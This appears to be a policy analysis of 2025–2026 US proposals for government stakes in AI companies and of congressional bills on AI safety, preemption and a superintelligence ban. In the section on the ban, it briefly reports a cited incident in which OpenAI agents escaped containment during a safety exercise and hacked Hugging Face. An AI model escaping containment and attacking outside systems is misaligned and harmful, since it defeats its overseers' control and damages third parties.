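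In December 2008, a bill to rescue the car industry stalled in the Senate when 52 senators voted to end debate, 8 short of the 60 needed. Eight days later, President George W. Bush, a Republican, lent the carmakers money from the bank rescue fund. Under President Obama, the government took a stake of about 61 percent in General Motors. It sold its last shares in 2013, at a total loss of around $11 billion.

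Intel was struggling in 2025 but was not about to collapse, and the government set no date for selling its shares. Opponents in Congress delayed the bank rescue for four days by voting against it, but Congress never voted on the Intel deal. Republican senators blocked the bill to rescue the carmakers, but a Republican president then funded the rescue with other money.

### The AI proposals of 2026

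Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 talks had lasted more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a share in the growth AI produces.

Senator Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted a much larger stake. He set out his plan on 1 June in a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Sanders 2026). Four days later, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that public stakes in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and "almost" a partnership with the American public, but he promised only to look into the idea. Axios' *Trump* (2026) notes that industry supporters had been discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

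Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax that companies would pay in new shares, giving the government half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a federal fund. It would receive nothing for them, so if the company was worth $100 billion, the existing owners' holdings would fall to about $50 billion. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

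The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, advanced robots or large models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's AI reporting order. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so Alphabet could not keep Google DeepMind and its search engine in the same company.

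A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose directors. These directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block almost anything, and it would usually win shareholder votes because the other shareholders would seldom all vote against it. The bill therefore combines state ownership with substantial control.

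The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance. The Supreme Court has been weakening such limits on removal for years. If it struck this one down, the president could replace the commissioners at will, and would therefore have great influence over every large AI company in the country.

A press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, explains where the dividend would come from:

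$7 trillion × 5 percent = $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American

The release adds, misleadingly, that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but if their price fell, its fund and the annual payments would shrink.

In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had offered the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes a source who described the talks as very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that the news came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

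Altman presented the offer as a way to share the benefits of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby raises the possibility that Altman was trying to win over the government or the public. Both could be true. A company that expects regulators to delay its products has an obvious reason to offer the government a stake.

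Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among supporters of a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) because the company had raised the idea in its own policy proposals. But by early July Anthropic had not discussed a federal stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic was suing the administration, and supporting a fund that takes shares from every AI company does not commit it to giving the administration shares.

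### What has happened since July

By early December 2026, nobody had announced a federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that no details of the White House's discussions were public by July. In August, Sanders's bill still had only one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

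The government has kept investing elsewhere in the technology industry. The Congressional Research Service lists $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, and $874 million for seven semiconductor companies. The government's holdings include companies that supply the AI industry, but none of the leading developers.

eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* relays a report that senior officials had considered public ownership of shares in AI companies, held either in Trump Accounts or in a sovereign wealth fund. Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children, and the government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028.

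Private donors then started giving shares themselves. New Treasury rules let wealthy people give shares in their own companies to millions of children, as long as the gift goes through a charity (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). Shotwell, the president of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, pledged two million shares in October. In late November, Musk and SpaceX promised two more shares for every active Trump Account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*).

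SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, so these gifts will give many American children a small share in a frontier AI company. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an Anthropic founder would also make a large gift to the accounts soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not say that the government would receive any shares.

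### Who supports state shareholdings

Trump, Bessent and Lutnick have all promoted shareholdings, and Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump would rather give people shares than cash. Several other Republicans objected to the Intel deal on principle. Senator Rand Paul called it a step towards socialism, and Senator Thom Tillis compared the result to a Soviet state enterprise. Nikki Haley, who ran against Trump for the Republican nomination in 2024, predicted that the deal would lead to more subsidies and less productivity.

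Free-market think tanks mostly agree with the objectors. Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government control of AI in general, and the American Action Forum argues that putting federal officials in boardrooms would slow innovation. But some of Trump's supporters dislike AI companies more than they dislike government, so they care little about defending the companies' freedom from the state. Lichtenberg describes how Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has used his podcast to attack the companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few technologists.

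Many on the left had supported public shareholdings before Trump did. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that chipmakers give the government shares, or rights to buy them, in return for CHIPS Act grants, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment. Sanders quickly welcomed the Intel deal in 2025. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott have argued for publicly owned companies that compete with private ones. Even so, no Democratic senator had co-sponsored Sanders's AI bill by August 2026.

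Voters' general attitudes to capitalism and socialism still divide along traditional party lines. Gallup found in 2025 that 74 percent of Republicans viewed capitalism favourably and 14 percent viewed socialism favourably. Among Democrats, the figures were 42 and 66 percent. These answers are poor evidence of how voters view particular deals, because many Republicans might not regard a profitable investment by Trump as socialism. They are probably better evidence of how voters would react to a Democratic president who wanted to buy half of OpenAI.

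### Did opposition on principle change any decision?

No Republican objection is known to have stopped or reduced a deal with a willing company. The Intel purchase went ahead, and dozens more followed. Paul and Tillis had no vote on any of them. They would have needed a new law to prevent the next one, and Trump could have vetoed it.

The Biden administration decided against taking shares in chipmakers, mostly for practical and legal reasons. Harrell writes that most chipmakers would have refused the grants on those terms and carried on manufacturing in Asia. The administration also thought Congress had intended the programme for grants and loans, and it worried about the 1945 act on government corporations. Instead of taking shares, it required companies with grants above $150 million to share some of any unexpectedly high profits. Intel accepted the government's terms in 2025 because its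 bargaining position had become much weaker.

Ideology probably matters more for Sanders's plan. Roll Call (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although the broader idea of sharing AI profits had support in both parties and in the industry. Republican principles plausibly explain the bill's poor prospects, but they cannot explain why no Democrat had sponsored it. Democrats may have doubted that it was constitutional, feared the companies' lobbying or seen no point in backing a bill they expected to fail.

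Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). A lack of money is a more likely obstacle than opposition in principle. Norway and Alaska financed their funds with oil revenue, while the federal government runs a large deficit and would have to borrow, sell assets or persuade companies to donate.

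Party ideology therefore seems to restrain Congress much more than it restrains a president. Republicans also seem to accept a minority stake that a company has agreed to sell. Their response is untested in a case where Trump demands shares and the company refuses.

### The arguments for and against stakes

Supporters argue that taxpayers who help a company should share in its success. That argument is persuasive for Intel, which received billions in public money, but weaker for AI companies, because private investors have paid for most of their growth. Sanders answers that the public contributed too, since developers trained their models on centuries of human writing, art and code. His bill cites Alaska, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 from a fund built on oil revenue.

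The comparison with oil is imperfect. Alaska owned much of the land its oil came from, and oil is used up when it is burned. The books and programs used to train AI models have many different owners, who still have them after training. Their contribution may justify payments to authors or higher taxes without justifying federal ownership of half the industry.

Taxes could serve much the same purpose as a small shareholding. If a company makes $100 of taxable profit, the 21 percent federal tax leaves $79 for its shareholders. A government that owned 5 percent would be entitled to $3.95 of that. Over time, it would gain about as much from raising the company's tax rate to 25 percent. But a tax increase has to pass Congress, while a company can offer shares at any time.

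Another argument for government shareholdings is that they would give the public some say over a dangerous technology. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and his commission would have enough votes to do it. A 5 percent holding would carry too few votes for that, and would give the government less influence than it already has as a customer and regulator.

The most serious objection is that the government would be regulating companies it partly owned. Axios points out that a federal stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether officials restrict one of the company's models. At first, the sums would be small relative to the federal budget. If a safety delay cut the value of an $850 billion company by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose $4.25 billion.

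The conflict would become much worse if voters received the dividends. A 10 percent fall in Sanders's $7 trillion fund would cut the annual payment by about $100 a person. Every household would then have a reason to complain about a delay, even one that prevented a disaster. Sanders's commissioners would have a legal duty to consider public safety, but voters would still complain to Congress and the president.

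Another danger is that officials might favour companies in which the government holds shares when granting contracts, permits or early approval. Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give up a 5 percent stake would reduce the temptation to favour one of them over another, but it would not protect a new competitor in which the government had no shares.

A fund that held only AI shares would also be a risky investment. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight large technology companies with AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, and that earlier technology booms often ended in a crash. Tax revenue and pension savings already depend heavily on these companies, so a crash would reduce both at the same time as it reduced payments from the fund.

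### What 5, 51 and 100 percent would cost

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Private investors had valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion that summer. For comparison, the federal government spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

| | 5 percent | 51 percent | 100 percent |
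|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ($850 billion) | $42.5 billion | $434 billion | $850 billion |
| Anthropic ($1.75 trillion) | $87.5 billion | $893 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| Both companies | $130 billion | $1.33 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Both, as a share of annual defence spending | 13 percent | 133 percent | 260 percent |

Buying 5 percent of each company would cost about as much as seven weeks of defence spending, which Congress could afford. Buying both outright would cost more than two and a half years of defence spending, not including Google DeepMind. DeepMind has no share price of its own, and its parent, Alphabet, was worth around $4 trillion at the start of 2026.

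Buying control would probably cost more than the $1.33 trillion that 51 percent of the two companies is worth at market prices. Buyers usually pay a premium for a whole company or a majority of it, and a premium of 30 percent would raise the cost to about $1.7 trillion. If the government bought new shares from the companies, as it did with Intel, its payment would add to their value. A 51 percent stake, including 51 percent of that cash, would then cost about $2.7 trillion even without a premium.

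Owning a majority of a company's shares might not give the government control. Alphabet's founders hold special shares with about half the votes, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. The government would also have to change these arrangements, by agreement or by law.

Delay has also made a majority stake more expensive. At Anthropic's valuation in February 2026, 51 percent of the company would have cost $194 billion. By late November, the same stake would have cost more than four times as much. Congress might become willing to nationalise a company only after it had proved how powerful its models were, but by then investors would also have recognised this and driven up the price.

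Since Anthropic's flotation, the government could buy its shares on the stock exchange without the company's consent, provided officials had the money and legal authority. But a 5 percent stake would cost $87.5 billion, more than the $81 billion of shares Anthropic sold in the flotation, the largest ever, so buying that much would push up the price. The board could also try to stop a hostile buyer from accumulating a larger stake.

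### Which steps need money from Congress

Several ways of acquiring shares do not require the president to spend any money.

| Route | Does it need money from Congress? | Would the government own the shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares, as with Intel | Yes, though an existing programme may supply it | Yes |
| Demanding a golden share in return for a permit, as with U.S. Steel | No | Yes, but with no claim on profits |
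| Taxing companies in shares, as Sanders proposes | No, but it needs a new act | Yes |
| Accepting donated shares, as OpenAI reportedly offered | Not to receive them | Yes |
| Letting donors give shares to Trump Accounts | No | No |

Officials could try to pay for AI shares with money from an existing programme, as they did for Intel. Title III of the Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate, but all the money Congress has provided for that act since 2020 would buy only about 0.5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic. A much larger stake would need a new appropriation.

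Sanders's tax would avoid the cost of a purchase, but the companies or their shareholders would probably challenge it in court. They could argue that a tax that takes half of a company is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation.

A donated share would require neither an appropriation nor compensation, but the government would still need legal authority to hold it. Harrell points to the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that Congress created in 2018 to invest in development projects. The agency may buy or "otherwise acquire" minority stakes, and he thinks this arguably lets it accept shares that a company hands over as part of a deal with another agency. The law might therefore allow it to hold a share of OpenAI, though that would be an unusual holding for a development agency.

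Paying the profits to citizens would require approval from Congress. Officials must deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and the government can spend it only if Congress appropriates it. A president could therefore accept 5 percent of OpenAI on his own, but he would need Congress to use the dividends to send every American a cheque. Gifts to Trump Accounts avoid this requirement because they go directly to the children, but they give the government no votes or influence over the company.

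The Congress that meets in January 2027 could pass a law creating a small AI fund more easily than the previous Congress could. Democrats will have enough senators to pass it through budget reconciliation, if it fits the rules, and Trump has praised the idea. But Democrats would have to decide whether to give his administration shares in companies it regulates. Sanders has since proposed banning superintelligence, and may no longer be satisfied with public ownership of half of the companies trying to build it.

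## Bills in Congress to license, ban or protect AI development, 2025–2026

A president can negotiate for shares, change suppliers or invite companies to submit models for testing, but cannot license or ban AI models without Congress. Legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, Congress had passed none that licensed frontier models, banned them or required companies to test them. The proposal that got furthest would have protected AI companies from regulation by the states.

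### The attempt to block state AI laws

States such as California and New York set the main binding safety rules for frontier developers, requiring them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AI companies dislike following several sets of rules. Congress could spare them this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a large tax and spending bill that would also have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans chose that bill because it was going through budget reconciliation. Reconciliation limits what a bill may contain, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had outlawed AI imitations of musicians' voices, agreed to a five-year version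 and then changed her mind. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the provision, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for deletion once he knew he would lose. With every Democrat opposed, four of the 53 Republicans were enough to defeat him. Reconciliation had removed the filibuster, but Republicans still disagreed about the rights of states.

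That November, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's support. Congress almost never lets that bill fail, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, which then meant at least seven Democrats. Some Republicans also wanted states to keep the power to protect children and prevent fraud. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that leaders gave up in early December. Negotiators had blocked the proposal before either chamber voted on it.

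Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some grants from the states concerned. But an order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force. By early June 2026 Illinois legislators had passed another frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Acting first gave Trump less of an advantage than Howell's theory suggests, because he had to wait for judges to strike the laws down.

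The president still needed Congress to override state laws. In a framework, the White House asked it to override those that impose "undue burdens" but to leave states their general powers over fraud, consumer protection and where data centres are built. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would also keep states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

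### The FRONTIER Act

After the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, some legislators proposed preempting state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required regular audits of the largest developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

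Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, however, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

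Obernolte and Trahan then put the rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. They introduced it on 23 July, and it became the main AI safety bill before Congress. It has three main parts:

- Frontier developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
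- The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue according to PolicyRisk, must also let independent evaluators assess them. Commerce licenses the evaluators.
- The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The act combines compulsory reporting and testing (step 2) with an emergency power that resembles step 3, because officials could stop a release, although companies would not need a licence to release a model. According to BillTrack50, the emergency power covers development as well as deployment, so officials could use it to halt a training run.

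The penalties are fairly small for companies of this size. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $5 billion in revenue that ignored one requirement for 30 days would owe at most:

$1 million × 30 = $30 million, or 0.6 percent of its revenue

According to PolicyRisk, the civil penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million, which might not deter a company that expected to earn billions from the model. The company's executives would probably worry more about possible criminal charges.

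The act would override state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave consumer and child protection to the states. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the civil penalties. This partly solves the problem the TikTok act exposed, because a president could not suspend all enforcement by instructing the Justice Department, but could still decline to use the emergency power.

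In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a tougher Senate bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in court, and the bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Thune and Cruz are senior Republicans, and their party would normally resist giving officials this power over private companies. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027. Within three weeks the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text, and one unresolved question was who would run the safety tests.

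### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require independent evaluation and use thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The two differ mainly in how the government could stop a model.

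| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company need a licence to release a model? | No | No |
| Who can evaluate models? | Organisations that Commerce has licensed | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| How can the government block a model? | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Commerce has to persuade a federal court |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | Federal law overrides most of them | The same, and states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risks |

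Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company. Licensing does not remove that incentive, though it lets officials exclude evaluators who do poor work.

The rules for going to court are more contentious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. That omission may matter less than it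 seems, because Commerce would have to prove a grave and imminent danger to win. Delay is the bigger problem, because a dispute over technical evidence might take weeks, even though a judge can issue a temporary order within a day, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

However, court approval would help the law survive a prior restraint challenge if judges treat releasing a model as speech.

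The draft would also forbid every other agency and official to suspend a model. A president who tried to do so would be acting against a statute, as Truman was when he lost control of the steel mills he had seized. Anthropic had good reason to want this protection after its year of disputes with the administration. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Both fears are reasonable, and the law would limit a president responding to a real disaster as well as a hostile one.

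Hashim's most important objection is that the draft would be hard to update. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and neither could the states, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Because Congress seldom passes major laws, a weak statute passed in 2027 might remain in force long after the models it was written for were no longer in use.

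Anthropic had taken a firmer public position in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the company proposed compulsory testing and fines that would increase with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue. In a statement after the leak, reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that people treat a circulated bill as its author's request. That seems right, especially when the author is a company that legislators regard as a supporter of strict rules.

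### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the bill that would give the federal government the most control over AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released it on 23 September 2026. Sanders had announced it three weeks earlier, citing an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

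The act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The act would combine a ban with a licensing system (step 3) but leave the companies privately owned.

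The scope of the ban depends on how the act defines superintelligence. In their summary, Sanders and Casar include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That is a fair reading of the first part of the definition, because models already match or beat most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of office work, and the summary does not say how broad the range must be or which humans to compare them with. A court could refuse to enforce a criminal law that did not clearly state what it prohibited. The second part, on disempowerment, is closer to what most people mean by a dangerous superintelligence,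 but a test for it would be hard to design.

The pause would also make AI companies, which usually gain from delay, depend on Washington to act. Under this act, advanced development would stay illegal until the department was running, so senators could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm its head, and a president could do so by leaving it without staff.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the act, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It had not become law by early December. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Reason, Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, also urged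 the Senate to consider such a ban (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). This narrower ban might attract more support because it targets a particular way of developing AI, but officials would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from the coding that AI already does for every leading developer.

### How the 2026 election changed the vote counts

Democrats won both chambers in November. If every Democrat voted for a bill to control AI, it would need far fewer Republican votes than before.

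| Stage | Votes needed | Republicans needed after the 2024 election | Republicans needed after the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | 3 | None |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 75 | 30 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 20 | 11 |

The election also means that Democrats will chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee from January, and so control their timetables. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House committee, which received it in July. Cruz, who currently chairs the Senate committee, cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

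Suppose Obernolte and Trahan reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, with its preemption clause unchanged.

The bill went to the House Science Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, so the chair of either could slow it down. Democrats who want to keep state laws would be the most likely opponents, because unions and consumer groups would press them to remove preemption. Removing it would please those Democrats but give Republicans less reason to support the bill.

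On the House floor, Democrats can lose 42 votes without needing any Republicans. Members from California, New York and Illinois have the most obvious reason to object, since their states have passed frontier safety legislation. Those states elected 76 Democrats to the House in 2024. If a little over half that number voted against the bill, it would need Republican votes, and its Republican sponsors could probably supply some.

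**Senate.** If all 56 Democrats supported the bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Josh Hawley of Missouri would probably support it, because he has sponsored stricter AI bills. Thune and Cruz might follow if the bill stayed close to what they had discussed with Klobuchar, and Charles Grassley of Iowa has worked with Democrats on regulating large technology companies. But Thune and Cruz wanted to override state laws. If Democrats dropped this preemption, Cruz would probably vote to block the bill, as would Rand Paul, who objects to most federal intervention in business. If they kept it and six Democrats refused to support the bill, they would need ten Republicans.

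President Trump resisted calls for more oversight in September, including calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and he could veto the FRONTIER Act. But he has asked Congress for preemption since 2025, and the bill would give the emergency power to his Commerce Secretary. Both make him more likely to sign it than a bill with the same safety rules and no preemption.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no comparable concession to offer him, and nothing suggests that Democrats are united behind it.

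Democrats have not yet settled on a bill of their own. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, proposed mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He lost the leadership race, but evaluation has support well beyond his campaign. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI to help the Senate keep up with the technology. The committee could give senators better information, but if it also gained the power to approve bills, supporters of AI controls would have to get their bills through one more committee.

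### Campaign spending and lobbying

Two groups planned to spend heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee with billionaire backers, wanted legislators who favour light regulation, while Public First supported candidates who favour safety rules. Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million during the year and that Public First was receiving $20 million from Anthropic, one of its donors.

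Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. Spending against one candidate can lead other legislators to decide that AI safety is not worth the trouble, especially when voters care little about it. In the November exit polls, however, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Legislators who support guardrails can still disagree about preemption, evaluators and who may block a model.

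Companies spend much less on lobbying than on elections. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. But a small sum can buy a lot of influence over details that few voters will notice. Anthropic says it wrote a bill because legislators wanted to see its policy ideas in that form. A company that supplies the first draft influences the negotiations before anyone votes, and outsiders could object to Anthropic's draft only because it leaked.

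### Alliances across party lines

Neither party has a single position on AI. The senators who defeated preemption in 2025 included Republicans who defend states' rights and Democrats who want strong consumer protection. Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt their construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

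Hawley has worked with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on some of the strongest proposals. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deployment. It would also have required the Energy Department to suggest ways of managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. This did not commit the government to a takeover, but it is striking that a Republican senator put the word "nationalisation" in a bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later.

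These alliances can block measures more easily than they can pass them. People who voted together to keep state AI laws did not have to agree on what those laws should say, but to pass a federal bill they would have to agree on one text. Sanders wants a new federal department and public ownership of half the industry, which few of Bannon's followers would welcome. Obernolte and Trahan have come closest to a workable compromise, partly because they began with reports and evaluations, which restrict companies less than a ban would.

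### Does gridlock protect liberty?

Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in 1788 on the grounds that stopping bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. Supporters of a slow Congress make the same argument, and it has some force on AI. If Congress could act on a simple majority, it might have banned state safety laws for ten years in one session and outlawed advanced AI development in another. Companies could not plan around such changes, and a hurried criminal law with a vague definition could send researchers to prison for work that was legal when they started it.

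The opposite argument is that when Congress does nothing, officials still control AI, but under fewer public rules. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish its testing framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for documents, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Under a statute, companies would at least have known what the government could demand and had a clear basis for challenging its demands.

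Each argument is right about different measures. Gridlock has so far protected companies from federal licensing, a ban and compulsory purchase, but it has done little to protect them from lost contracts, export restrictions or pressure to volunteer for testing, because presidents already have some authority over these. A new law also doesn't always increase state control. Anthropic's draft would give the government a new power to block models but take away other powers, so a legislator who distrusts presidents could reasonably prefer it to no law.
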